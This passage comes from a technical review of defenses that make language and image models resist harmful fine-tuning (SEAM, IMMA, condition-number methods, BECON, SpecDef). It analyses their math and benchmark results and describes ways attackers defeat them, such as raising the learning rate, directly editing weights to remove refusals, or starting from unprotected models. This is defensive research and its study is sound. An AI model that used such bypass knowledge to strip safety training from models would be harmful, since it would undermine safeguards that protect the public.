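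The attacks suggest that the trap extends well beyond the starting point. Qi and colleagues largely defeated TAR by using a lower learning rate for the first steps, but a lower rate only postponed SEAM's collapse. At a learning rate of 0.000001, SEAM's general accuracy was 45.5 percent after 2,500 steps, 39.2 after 12,500 and 25.7 after 50,000. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough measure of how far the weights could have moved. Three runs with a product of 0.0125 ended with similar accuracy, between 39 and 43 percent, although one took 250 steps and another 12,500. Every run with a product of 0.025 or more ended close to guessing. The damage therefore seems to accumulate with distance rather than result from oversized steps. However, the long runs had no undefended model for comparison, so some of the decline may come from the length of the training.

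Trying to undo the opposition did not help the fine-tuner either. When the researchers added a term to the attack to push the cosine back up, the model collapsed at a lower learning rate than before. Freezing layers 10 to 20 reduced the damage, leaving accuracy at 37.3 percent instead of 25.8 percent at a learning rate of 0.0001, but harmfulness stayed below 7.

Opposed gradients may explain how the collapse begins better than how it ends. The collapsed model produces strings of common words, as one would expect if it had learned word frequencies and little else. Such a model would also predict fluent harmful answers badly, so the fine-tuner's loss can't have fallen to a useful level. The collapsed model was also very hard to train, and its general accuracy was still below 26 percent after 50 more passes through 10,000 examples, whether benign, harmful or mixed. Wang and colleagues tried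 only one learning rate for this repair, but the result is easier to explain with a plateau, where neither loss is low, than with gradients that keep lowering one loss while raising the other.

The trap also depends on the attacker using gradient descent. When the researchers edited the weights directly to suppress refusals, the attack succeeded 98 percent of the time on the SEAM model and 99 percent on the undefended one, so SEAM had evidently left much of the harmful ability in place. Further training on more varied refusals reduced the attack's success rate to 36 percent.

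### Whether collapse counts as success

Wang et al. and *A Few Steps Further* both assume that an attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defense can succeed by preventing either one. This assumption is reasonable for a single run. A harmfulness score alone would be misleading, because a model that refuses and a model that produces gibberish would score as equally safe.

A collapsed model is a real obstacle to an attacker using a fine-tuning service, because the attacker has paid for the run, never had the weights, and has to submit another dataset to try again. The main risk is that honest customers whose data resemble the harmful examples could receive a ruined model without knowing why.

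When the weights are public, it hardly matters how hard a collapsed SEAM model is to repair, because the fine-tuner can delete it and start over from the original file. The fine-tuner also learns from each failed run roughly where the collapse begins. The defense succeeds only if every setting the fine-tuner has the resources to try ends in refusal or collapse. The results on the two Llama 3 models suggest that some settings between those two outcomes leave the model with a little harmful ability and a little general ability.

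An attacker can also start from an unprotected model. The ordinary release of Llama-2-7B, for example, reached a harmfulness of 77.5 after 250 steps and still had a general accuracy of 50.6 percent. Collapse can deny an attacker only the advantage that the protected model has over the best unprotected model available, so it is most useful to a developer whose model is well ahead of everything already released.

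## Ill-conditioned curvature and plateaus

SEAM and CTRAP attach a cost to learning the target behavior. Other methods try to slow the learning itself, by making the loss steep in some directions and nearly flat in others so that no single learning rate suits them all. If the curvature of a loss lies between σ_min and σ_max everywhere, and σ_min is positive, its condition number is

κ = σ_max/σ_min

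A round bowl has a κ of 1, and a long, narrow valley has a large κ. At a learning rate of 1/σ_max, gradient descent obeys the bound

‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²

where θ* is the minimum and t is the number of steps. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) gives two proofs. The right-hand side halves in about 7 steps if κ is 10, and in about 6,900 if κ is 10,000. A somewhat higher learning rate, 2/(σ_min + σ_max), cuts the guaranteed number of steps to about a quarter, according to Bubeck's monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014), but the number still grows in proportion to κ.

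This bound limits how slow gradient descent can be but not how fast, so a defender cannot use it to guarantee that fine-tuning will be slow.

### Immunizing image generators

The name "model immunization" comes from work on image generators that did not mention curvature. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, wanted to stop people from teaching a released generator to copy an artist's style or to draw something its developer had erased. Earlier protections altered the artists' images, so every artist had to apply them. IMMA alters the model instead. As in MLAC, the defender looks for weights θ that leave a simulated fine-tuner with a high loss:

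max over θ of L(θ, φ*), where φ* minimizes L(θ, φ) over φ

Here φ is the set of weights the fine-tuner trains, which may be part of the original model or a LoRA add-on. The inner loop takes one gradient step per round, starting from the previous round's φ, so the simulated attack gets longer as training goes on. If the defender and the fine-tuner train the same weights, the defender's update also starts from the fine-tuned values. IMMA then alternates steps down and up the harmful loss, whereas MLAC returns to the original weights each time. When Zheng and Yeh removed either of these features, the fine-tuner could learn the concept.

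One test of IMMA used versions of Stable Diffusion from which another method had erased one of ten kinds of object. A classifier recognized the erased object in 1.3 percent of the images. Three epochs of LoRA fine-tuning raised this to 45.5 percent without IMMA, but only to 2.2 percent with it. IMMA also lowered accuracy on the other nine objects from 70.6 to 49.3 percent, so some of the resistance may come from the model generating all objects less well.

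IMMA was less reliable against DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image generator a new object from a few photographs. Across ten objects, it lowered the similarity between the generated images and the photographs by an average of 12 percent on one measure, but the similarity rose for two of the objects.

### Condition numbers in a linear model

Zheng and Yeh had no definition of an immunized model and no account of when immunization is possible. With two colleagues, they supplied both for a simple case in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. The defender releases a matrix θ that turns an input x into features xᵀθ. The fine-tuner leaves θ alone and trains a linear classifier on the features, using squared error. Up to a constant factor, the Hessian of the fine-tuner's loss is

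H = θᵀKθ, with K = XᵀX

where each row of X is one of the fine-tuner's inputs. The defender wants H to have a higher condition number than K on the harmful task, and no higher a condition number than K on the permitted one. The model must also still perform the permitted task well.

Immunization generally requires the directions in which the harmful inputs vary most to differ from those in which the permitted inputs vary most. Suppose there are two features and K is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1 for the harmful data and 1 and 100 for the permitted data. Both datasets then have a condition number κ of 100. If θ multiplies the first feature by 10, the entries become 10,000 and 1 for the harmful data, and 100 and 100 for the permitted data. The harmful κ rises to 10,000 and the permitted κ falls to 1. If both datasets had entries of 100 and 1, every θ would give them the same κ and immunization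 would be impossible.

The paper expresses this with a formula for the singular values of H, but the formula is wrong in general. It gives the diagonal entries of H in a particular basis, which are the singular values only if H is diagonal in that basis. For example, if K has 1s on the diagonal and 0.5s elsewhere, and θ doubles the first feature, the formula gives 4 and 1, but the singular values are about 4.30 and 0.70. The conclusion about directions does not depend on this formula.

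The labels do not appear in H, so two tasks that use the same inputs have the same curvature. This method therefore could not block gender identification from a set of biographies while preserving profession identification from the same biographies.

To find θ, Zheng and colleagues add two penalties to the loss on the permitted task:

R_ill = 1 / [½(average σ²) − ½σ_min²]

R_well = ½σ_max² − ½(average σ²)

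The averages run over the squared singular values of the Hessian. Lowering R_ill on the harmful task pushes the smallest singular value away from the rest, and lowering R_well on the permitted task pulls the largest toward the rest. The defender multiplies each penalty's gradient by K⁻¹ before using it. If the steps are small enough and the extreme singular value is unique, an update on R_ill alone is guaranteed to raise κ, and one on R_well alone to lower it. This guarantee does not cover the actual algorithm, which applies both penalties and the ordinary loss at once.

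The table shows how much κ changed relative to the raw inputs for the linear models, and relative to the original model for the two image classifiers, ResNet18 and ViT.

| Model and harmful data | Harmful κ | Permitted κ | Permitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | × 18.9 | × 0.05 | not applicable |
| Linear, handwritten digits | × 6.3 | × 0.15 | not reported |
| ResNet18, car models | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
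| ResNet18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT, car models | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

The method succeeded for all 90 pairs of digit tasks, while directly optimizing the two condition numbers failed for 32 of them. On house-price data, IMMA's objective raised the harmful task's condition number 7-fold, but it also raised the permitted task's 3.5-fold. Fine-tuning on car models was slower after immunization with this method than with any competing method.

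These obstacles are modest, though. Even if training time were proportional to κ, a factor of 2.4 would mean only 2.4 times as many steps. A fine-tuner who trains only a linear classifier with squared error does not need gradient descent, since ordinary linear regression gives the best classifier directly. If θ is invertible, that classifier is as good as the best one on the raw inputs.

### Why a large κ is not enough

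Consider a loss with two weights:

L = (100x² + 0.01y²)/2

The curvatures are 100 and 0.01, so κ is 10,000 everywhere. With a learning rate of 0.01, which is 1/σ_max, one step from the point (1, 1) takes x to 0 and y to 0.9999. The loss falls from 50.005 to 0.005, a drop of more than 99.9 percent.

At (0, 100), the loss is almost the same, 50. But x is already at its best value, and each step shrinks y by only 0.01 percent, so halving the loss takes about 3,466 steps.

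Both runs have essentially the same condition number, learning rate and starting loss, but the gradient has length 100 at (1, 1) and length 1 at (0, 100). At (1, 1), nearly all the loss is in the steep direction, where gradient descent works well. A defender who raises κ without controlling the released model's position may therefore achieve nothing.

The steep direction still limits the learning rate at (0, 100), although the gradient has no component along it. Any rate above 0.02 makes the slightest error in x grow at every step, whereas without the steep direction the fine-tuner could use a rate of 100 and reach the bottom in one step. This slow point combines a small gradient with high curvature in another direction, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

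### Separate learning rates for each weight

This obstacle disappears if each weight has its own learning rate. With a rate of 0.01 for x and 100 for y, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step from anywhere. Adam similarly scales each weight's update separately. Starting from (0, 100) with a learning rate of 1, it would move y by about 1 per step and halve the loss in about 30 steps.

The remedy works only if the steep and gentle directions line up with individual weights. Podorozhny (2026), in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, illustrates this by rotating such a bowl by 45 degrees. In the example above, both weights would then have a curvature of about 50, so scaling them separately could not treat the steep direction differently from the gentle one, and the condition number would stay at 10,000.

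In theory, Adam has only a limited advantage over ordinary gradient descent. *Towards Quantifying the Preconditioning Effect of Adam* (Das, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes Adam without momentum on quadratic losses with d weights. If the Hessian is diagonal, then for most random starting points the number of steps grows with d or κ, whichever is smaller. This is a large improvement over gradient descent when d is 2 and κ is 10,000. With 20 million LoRA weights, the guarantee is better than gradient descent's only if κ exceeds roughly 20 million. If the Hessian is far from diagonal, Adam can be slower than gradient descent.

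The effect of Adam's scaling on κ varies widely in practice. In networks trained to reproduce a single image, Podorozhny found that it reduced κ by factors of 16 to 887 on several designs. Where Adam stalled, the remaining κ was between 100,000 and 1 million. It is unknown how these figures compare with a language model's. A defender who expects fine-tuning with Adam would want the poor conditioning to be spread across many weights, but R_ill cannot favor this because it depends only on the singular values, which a rotation leaves unchanged.

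### Bounds from both sides

Nguyen and colleagues replace the one-sided guarantee with bounds in both directions. They again assume that all curvatures lie between a positive σ_min and σ_max, and that the learning rate η is below 2/σ_max. Let Δ_t be the gap between the loss after t steps and its minimum, and g_i the gradient at step i. The upper bound is

Δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^{t+1} Δ₀ + [(σ_max η − 1)²/(2σ_max)] Σ (1 − 1/κ)^{t−i} ‖g_i‖²

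If κ is above 2 and η is at least 1/(κσ_max), the lower bound is

Δ_{t+1} ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^{3(t+1)} Δ₀ − (η − 1/(κσ_max))(1 − 1/κ²) Σ (1 − 1/κ)^{3(t−i)} ‖g_i‖²

A similar bound covers lower learning rates. The sums run from i = 0 to t. (The published theorem starts them at i = 1, but the recursion in its proof starts at 0.)

The lower bound is the useful one for a defender because it implies that the loss must stay high if κ is large and the gradients are small along the whole path. For one step from (0, 100), it gives a remaining loss of at least 49.975, and the true value is 49.990. From (1, 1), it gives about −50, which is uninformative because the loss cannot be negative. If the sum started at 1, the bound from (1, 1) would be about 49.99, which is false because the actual loss is 0.005.

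Even from the slow starting point, (0, 100), the lower bound on the loss falls faster than the loss itself. After 3,466 steps, the true loss is 25, but the bound is only about 3. The bound drops below zero after about 4,050 steps.

### The BECON objective

The resulting method, BECON, trains on

L_align + λ₁L_plateau + λ₂ min_k ‖g_k‖² − λ₃ max_k ‖g_k‖²

L_align is the usual cross-entropy on refusals, and the g_k are harmful gradients from small groups of examples.

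BECON's plateau loss is almost the same as Booster's penalty on the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step, and both use a default step length of 0.1. BECON gives more weight to the examples whose loss drops most. When the losses fall, the weights are proportional to exp(drop/τ), so at the default τ of 0.5, an example whose loss falls by 0.6 counts 2.7 times as much as one whose loss falls by 0.1. The plateau loss favors a plateau over the harmful optimum no more than Booster's penalty does, and BECON relies on L_align to favor the plateau.

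The last two terms are meant to widen the range of curvatures. Computing the Hessian of a large language model is infeasible, so Nguyen and colleagues approximate it with products of gradients. They split a batch of B harmful examples into groups of M and compute the average gradient g_k of each group. If G is the matrix whose columns are these gradients, the estimate is

Ĥ = (M²/B) GGᵀ

The largest curvature of Ĥ is at least (M²/B) max_k ‖g_k‖², and the smallest nonzero one is at most (M²/B) min_k ‖g_k‖². The condition number of Ĥ is the ratio of the two, so if the four groups have squared gradient lengths of 9, 4, 4 and 1, it is at least 9. Lengthening the longest gradient and shortening the shortest raises this bound. To change these lengths, the defender uses the derivative of ‖g‖², which is 2Hg and can be estimated by comparing gradients at two nearby points, as in SEAM.

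Ĥ is a crude measure of curvature. The default batch of 16 is split into four groups of four, so Ĥ has at most four nonzero curvatures, whereas the model has millions of trainable weights. The derivation also requires labels sampled from the model's own predictions, but the implementation uses the actual harmful answers, so the two terms directly control the size of harmful gradients. Using sampled labels changed the harmful score by at most 1.7 points. To check that the terms affect the real spectrum, the researchers tracked one LoRA module in a model with 0.6 billion weights. The module's largest curvature rose during training, its smallest fell, and κ increased.

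### Can a plateau be high?

BECON's theory makes a high plateau hard to build. If every curvature is at least σ_min, then

Δ ≤ ‖∇L‖²/(2σ_min)

so a small gradient usually means that the loss is close to its minimum. At (0, 100) the gradient has length 1 and σ_min is 0.01, which allows a gap of exactly 50. For a harmful loss that is 2 above its minimum to have a gradient of length 0.01, σ_min could be at most 0.000025. Making the gradient ten times shorter at the same height would require a σ_min a hundred times smaller.

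Nguyen and colleagues respond in an appendix that L_align keeps the model near weights where it refuses, and that BECON lowers σ_min, which loosens the limit on the gap. They also report that, before any attack, models gave harmful answers to 0.67 percent of test requests after BECON and 0.81 percent after ordinary alignment.

The math in this answer is correct, but it shows only that a high plateau is possible. The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers the model's answers, not its harmful loss. For example, Booster's training also included refusals, yet its harmful loss was far lower than after ordinary alignment. Measuring BECON's harmful loss would be a much better test.

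Language models do not satisfy the theory's assumptions. Podorozhny notes that networks with more weights than they need have many curvatures indistinguishable from zero. Their κ is therefore enormous or undefined even without a defense, yet they still fine-tune quickly. As at the point (1, 1), much of an ordinary pretrained model's harmful gradient apparently lies in directions where gradient descent makes good progress.

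If σ_min approaches zero, 1/κ vanishes and the lower bound reduces to

Δ_{t+1} ≥ Δ₀ − η Σ ‖g_i‖²

On a convex loss, each gradient descent step lowers the loss by at most the learning rate η times the squared gradient norm. This bound does not contain the condition number, although σ_max still limits η. Where the loss curves downward, a step can lower it by more.

On a convex loss, the gradient never grows during gradient descent at these learning rates, so a fine-tuner who starts on a plateau will keep getting small gradients. But a real network's loss can have a plateau that ends in a steep drop, as the late, rapid recovery of SOPHON's classifiers under Adam suggests. BECON measures flatness only within a distance of 0.1 from the released weights. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only gradient descent on the full dataset, but the attacks in their experiments used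 AdamW, a variant of Adam, on small batches.

### BECON on a fine-tuning service

The theory may still have led to a useful method. In the main tests, a customer submitted 1,000 examples, 20 percent of them harmful, and the provider trained LoRA weights at a learning rate of 0.00001. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after this training. "Curvature terms" means BECON without the plateau loss.

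| Model | Permitted task | Ordinary alignment | Booster | Curvature terms | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Film reviews | 36.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | News topics | 34.6 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | School mathematics | 23.9 | 9.1 | 20.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Film reviews | 40.8 | 28.5 | 20.0 | 16.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | News topics | 39.9 | 19.2 | 14.2 | 4.2 |
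| Gemma-2-9B | School mathematics | 32.1 | 22.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | Film reviews | 33.9 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | News topics | 31.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | School mathematics | 14.5 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

BECON had or tied for the lowest score in eight of the nine tests, and accuracy on the permitted task was higher than after ordinary alignment in all nine. It also worked when the harmful examples came from a different collection. With 10 percent harmful data mixed into film reviews, the score was 2.7, compared with 15.8 for ordinary alignment.

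An adaptation of the earlier condition-number method to Llama-2-7B gave no protection. Its harmful scores were between 27.8 and 38.6, slightly worse than those of ordinary alignment. Nguyen and colleagues made this adaptation themselves, so a better version may exist.

It is less clear whether BECON needs both components. On Llama-2-7B with school mathematics, the plateau loss alone gave a score of 10.4 in one comparison and 8.9 in another, and adding the curvature terms lowered it to 3.7. But on the same model with news topics, the curvature terms alone did as well as the full method. On the newer Qwen3-4B with school mathematics, they did better, scoring 3.1 compared with 4.8. These results also don't isolate the effect of curvature, because one of the curvature terms shrinks a harmful gradient, much as the plateau loss does.

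### Relearning and released weights

Nguyen and colleagues also added the plateau and curvature terms to NPO and used the combination to unlearn hazardous biology in Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on WMDP biology started at 26 percent with or without the extra terms. After three epochs of relearning, it was 51 percent with NPO alone and still 26 percent with the combination. Raising the number of relearning examples to 60 increased these figures to 63 and 36 percent. These attacks were small and used a single learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues also do not report the unlearned models' general accuracy, so damage to the model could account for some of the resistance.

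In the hardest test, the fine-tuner has the weights and trains only on harmful data. The researchers ran this attack on Llama-2-7B with LoRA. They first varied the number of epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, then varied the learning rate over five epochs. The table again gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Attack | TAR | RepNoise | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs, rate 0.00001 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
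| 20 epochs, rate 0.00001 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 24.3 | 27.5 |
| 50 epochs, rate 0.00001 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| 5 epochs, rate 0.00005 | 56.1 | 9.6 | 34.5 | 34.3 |
| 5 epochs, rate 0.0001 | 55.8 | 54.5 | 49.1 | 47.9 |
| 5 epochs, rate 0.001 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 56.2 | 54.5 |

RepNoise's low scores in the second and fourth rows come from a lucky seed. With two other seeds it scored between 37 and 46, while BECON's scores hardly varied.

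BECON held only against the weakest attack. Raising the learning rate fivefold, which requires nothing extra from the fine-tuner, increased the score from 1.0 to 34.3. The score stayed below 6 in a separate test where the attacker trained all the weights, but that test used only 100 harmful examples and learning rates no higher than 0.00001. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. The method also lowered scores by about 4 to 5 points on two of four tests of general ability, while a third changed little and the fourth improved. Immunization took 5.7 hours, about twice as long as TAR or RepNoise, but needed less memory.

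Booster, which has no curvature terms, scores within about 3 points of BECON throughout the sweep. BECON's curvature terms helped on a fine-tuning service, where the provider fixed a low learning rate, but they added almost nothing once the fine-tuner could choose the rate. This may be because they barely change the largest curvature, which limits the learning rate. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues raise that curvature directly with SpecDef, which rescales the weights instead of training them.

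## Rewriting the weights without changing the outputs

SpecDef relies on the fact that many different sets of weights give a network exactly the same outputs. For example, a two-layer network might use ReLU activations, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output (or leaves it at zero), so a defender can double every weight in the first layer and halve every weight in the second without changing the network's outputs. This is called a function-preserving reparameterization. The loss on any text also stays the same, but gradient descent can behave very differently when it starts from the new weights.

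*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows how such a rescaling changes the loss surface. Multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α makes the first layer's gradient α times smaller and the second layer's α times larger. Curvatures within the first layer become α² times smaller and those within the second α² times larger, while the second derivatives that mix the two layers stay the same. With α = 100, the second layer's curvatures therefore rise 10,000-fold. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily high, unless the Hessian there is zero. They used this to argue against the idea that networks generalize well because they sit in flat minima, since the same function can have a flat minimum or a sharp one. For a defender, this means that high curvature need not reduce performance.

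### From rescaling to preconditioning

Suppose that A is an invertible matrix and that L(Aθ) = L(θ) for every θ. The defender releases θ′ = Aθ instead of θ. Differentiating both sides of L(Aθ) = L(θ) gives Aᵀ∇L(θ′) = ∇L(θ), so

∇L(θ′) = A⁻ᵀ∇L(θ)

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. A gradient step from the released weights is then

θ′ ← θ′ − ηA⁻ᵀ∇L(θ)

Multiplying by A⁻¹ translates this step back into the original weights:

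θ ← θ − ηA⁻¹A⁻ᵀ∇L(θ)

This is gradient descent on the original model with an extra matrix, A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ, called a preconditioner. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues derive this result and point out that it holds for the whole run if the fine-tuner uses plain gradient descent. Other optimizers and attacks that train only some of the weights need separate analysis.

In the two-layer network, the preconditioner multiplies the first layer's step by 1/α² and the second layer's by α². If α is 10, fine-tuning the rescaled model at a learning rate of 0.001 is the same as fine-tuning the original at 0.00001 for the first layer and 0.1 for the second. Adam distorts the rates less, to 0.0001 and 0.01, because its early steps hardly depend on the gradient's size. If A is a rotation, A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ is the identity matrix and plain gradient descent is unaffected.

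The effect is easy to produce in a language model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues trained Pythia-14M, a very small model, to memorize 128 arbitrary pairings of items and words. They started from six rescaled versions of the model with identical outputs and trained each on the same data in the same order. Reaching the same loss took between 865 and 1,825 steps, depending on the version.

Rescaling does not always change the condition number. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) describes two exceptions for a two-layer ReLU network. If the second derivatives that mix the layers determine the highest and lowest curvatures, rescaling has little effect because it does not change those derivatives. If both curvatures come from the same layer, rescaling multiplies them by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

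### Steep but fast

Like the steep bowl in the previous section, a rescaled model can have high curvature and still learn quickly. A model with two weights shows this. Its output is w₁w₂x, and with an input x of 1 and a target of 2, its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 2)². The weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both give an output of 1.

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (100, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | (−1, −1) | (−0.01, −100) |
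| Curvatures | 1 and 1 | 0.0001 and 10,000 |
| Learning-rate limit, 2/λ | 2 | 0.0002 |

The limit on the learning rate falls 10,000-fold. (In practice, a run from (1, 1) needs a rate below 0.5, because the curvature rises to 4 near the solution.) Yet from (100, 0.01), one step at a rate of 0.0001 moves w₂ from 0.01 to 0.02, and the output reaches 2. This small rate is enough because w₂, the weight that has to change, has a large gradient.

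Suppose the task also requires another weight, v, to move from 1 to 2, which adds ½(v − 2)² to the loss. With the other weights at (1, 1), a learning rate of 0.4 closes 40 percent of v's remaining gap at every step. With the others at (100, 0.01), the rate has to stay below 0.0002, and at a rate of 0.0001, v takes about 6,900 steps to close half the gap. If the software stores weights in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, v never moves, because the next number above 1 in that format is about 1.008 and an update of 0.0001 is lost to rounding.

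High curvature therefore obstructs fine-tuning when the target behavior also needs changes in gentler directions, or when the updates become too small to register.

### How SpecDef edits a model

The activation functions in most language models do not pass a change of scale straight through as ReLU does, so a defender cannot simply enlarge one layer and shrink the next. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues get around this by adding layers. SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, works like this:

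1. The defender selects a few weight matrices, five in the main language-model experiments.
2. A singular value decomposition splits each matrix W into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, W = UΣVᵀ. The entries of Σ, called singular values, give the amount of stretching in each direction.
3. The defender multiplies the largest singular values, 25 of them by default, by a factor α.
4. A new linear layer after the matrix shrinks the same directions by α, so that the pair computes exactly what W did.

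This is a one-off edit that requires no training, harmful examples, or simulated fine-tuner. Editing ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, takes less than 15 seconds.

SpecDef also tests whether curvature alone can obstruct fine-tuning. Methods such as TAR and BECON change a model's features and answers along with its loss surface, so it is hard to tell which change causes the resistance. SpecDef keeps the outputs the same, apart from rounding errors, so if the edited model trains differently, the cause must be how the weights represent the function.

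### The bound on curvature

To show that larger singular values raise the curvature, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues look at blocks of the Hessian that have the form of a product ABC. Here B is a weight matrix, while A and C depend on the data and the rest of the network. The largest singular value of the whole Hessian then satisfies

σ₁(H) ≥ σ_r(A) · σ₁(B) · σ_s(C) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂

where σ_r is the r-th largest singular value, and r and s can take whatever values give the strongest bound. The cosines measure how well the directions stretched by neighboring matrices line up. If the other factors stay fixed, multiplying σ₁(B) by α multiplies the bound by α. If the directions do not line up, a cosine can be zero, and the bound gives no information.

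The published proof for SpecDef applies this result to the wrong block of the Hessian, the second derivatives that pair the layer before the edit with the layer after it. Those derivatives depend only on the product of the edited matrix and the new layer. SpecDef preserves that product, so they cannot grow. The block that pairs the earlier layer with the new one grows with α, and the researchers measured it in their numerical tests. In a tiny network, raising the middle layer's largest singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the Hessian's from 1.5 to 580 on average, while the bound rose from 0.3 to 309.

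The bound covers only the curvature of the network's output, but the loss also curves because of the output's squared slope. According to the paper, this second part can partly offset the first when the model already fits the data well. It can also make the loss much steeper than the bound implies, and it accounts for all of the 10,000 in the two-weight example.

### Step counts that guarantee too little

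Rosati, Zeng and colleagues translate curvature into a number of fine-tuning steps. Let Λ be the largest curvature and D the distance from the starting weights to a point where the gradient is zero. For reducing the gradient's length to ε by gradient descent, they give

k ≥ (ΛD/ε)²

This is an upper bound on the number of steps the fine-tuner needs, though they call it a lower bound. The derivation starts from a limit on how large the smallest gradient norm can still be after k steps, and solves for the k at which that limit reaches ε. So (ΛD/ε)² steps are always enough, but far fewer may do. In the two-weight example, Λ is about 10,000 and D is 0.01, so the formula gives 100 million steps for reducing the gradient norm to 0.01. Gradient descent gets there in one.

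The paper's other step count, for Nesterov's accelerated method, is also a worst-case guarantee, but it grows only with the square root of the curvature. No method that uses only gradients can have a substantially better guarantee for every smooth convex loss, though a method may still make quick progress on a particular loss. The theory therefore proves that the fine-tuner's guarantee gets worse as curvature rises, but only experiments can show whether actual attacks become slower.

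### Results by multiplier

The main experiment used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already unlearned hazardous biology through a method called ELM. As in the RMU tests described earlier, each attack ended when the model scored 60 percent on WMDP biology or collapsed. The table gives the average number of steps and the final accuracy over three runs.

| Learning rate | Not edited | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1 million |
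|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 120 (62%) | 176 (42%) | 13 (20%) | 10 (22%) |
| 0.00001 | 26 (66%) | 16 (24%) | 10 (22%) | 10 (20%) |
| 0.00003 | 33 (65%) | 10 (22%) | 10 (19%) | 10 (18%) |

The researchers tested the model every ten steps, so the small numbers on the right mean that it had collapsed by the first or second check. Every run on an edited model in this table collapsed, except at the lowest rate with α = 1,000, where only some did. These collapses happened even though the attacks clipped large gradients and raised the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of the planned steps, much like the schedule that largely defeated TAR. At step 10, the learning rate was only about a fifth of its full value.

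SpecDef thus obstructed these attacks mainly by breaking the model. According to the theory, a fine-tuner who lowers the learning rate enough to avoid collapse gets updates too small to matter. The Llama experiments do not fully test this because they included no rate below 0.000001. They omitted lower rates because the unedited model learns nothing from them in 510 steps, but an edited model has larger gradients in some directions and might respond to them.

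Tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion suggest that this does happen. After another method had erased Van Gogh's style from the model, the researchers tried to restore it with 50 epochs of LoRA fine-tuning. The table shows, in percent on one measure of visual similarity, how much less the resulting images resembled Van Gogh-style reference images than an unprotected model's images did. A value near or below zero means no protection.

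| Learning rate | α = 10,000 | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 44 | 44 | 77 | 77 |
| 0.00001 | 33 | 40 | 77 | 77 |
| 0.000001 | −8 | 34 | 50 | 77 |
| 0.0000001 | −9 | −2 | 39 | 77 |

The value 77 recurs because those models evidently produced only black images. At the lower multipliers, protection failed once the learning rate was low enough, and raising α from 10,000 to 100,000 made that threshold ten times lower. Models defended with IMMA seem to have learned very little at the same low rates. So a moderate multiplier appears to shift the range of workable learning rates downward, as the two-weight example would suggest, and only an extreme one blocked fine-tuning at every rate tested.

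A multiplier that is too small can even help the fine-tuner, because larger gradients speed up learning as long as the model does not collapse. In harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B at the lowest learning rate, the unedited model took 293 steps to give harmful answers 60 percent of the time. With α = 1,000, runs ended after 33 steps on average, with a harmfulness of 67 percent, and not all of them had collapsed. The classifier sometimes labels gibberish as harmful, so harmfulness scores for collapsed runs are unreliable. At α = 10,000, most learning rates still had some runs that did not collapse. At 1 million, every run collapsed, with harmfulness below 5 percent.

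Protection also depends on the number of matrices edited. After fine-tuning on nude images, an unprotected image generator produced 311 instances of nudity in about 200 pictures, and one defended with IMMA produced 128. Editing all 48 matrices in the generator's cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the image, gave no protection at α = 100 but reduced the count to zero at α = 1,000. Editing only five of them left the count at 271 even at α = 10,000. On GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA, α = 1,000 was unreliable, but at α = 10,000 every run collapsed at all three rates tested.

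### Utility before and after fine-tuning

Before any fine-tuning, the edited model is about as useful as the original. At multipliers of 1,000, 100,000 and 1 billion, accuracy on MMLU changed by at most 0.6 points, and scores on three other tests of general ability changed by at most 1 point. TAR reduced general ability far more.

SpecDef has no benign trainability, though, because the high curvature obstructs training on every kind of data. A hospital that wants to adapt the model to its own records faces the same collapse as an attacker. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest that future methods could tie the high curvature to particular data. The edited model is also numerically fragile, and it broke immediately when the researchers tried quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. They describe this as a failed attack, but many ordinary users quantize models to run them on cheaper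 hardware. The method also adds layers, which can double the number of weights if the whole network is edited.

### Optimizers that correct for curvature

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues repeated the biology attack with Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon, using three learning rates for each. Sophia and AdaHessian might be expected to cope with SpecDef because they estimate the curvature for each weight and take smaller steps where it is high. Muon instead evens out each weight matrix's update so that no direction dominates.

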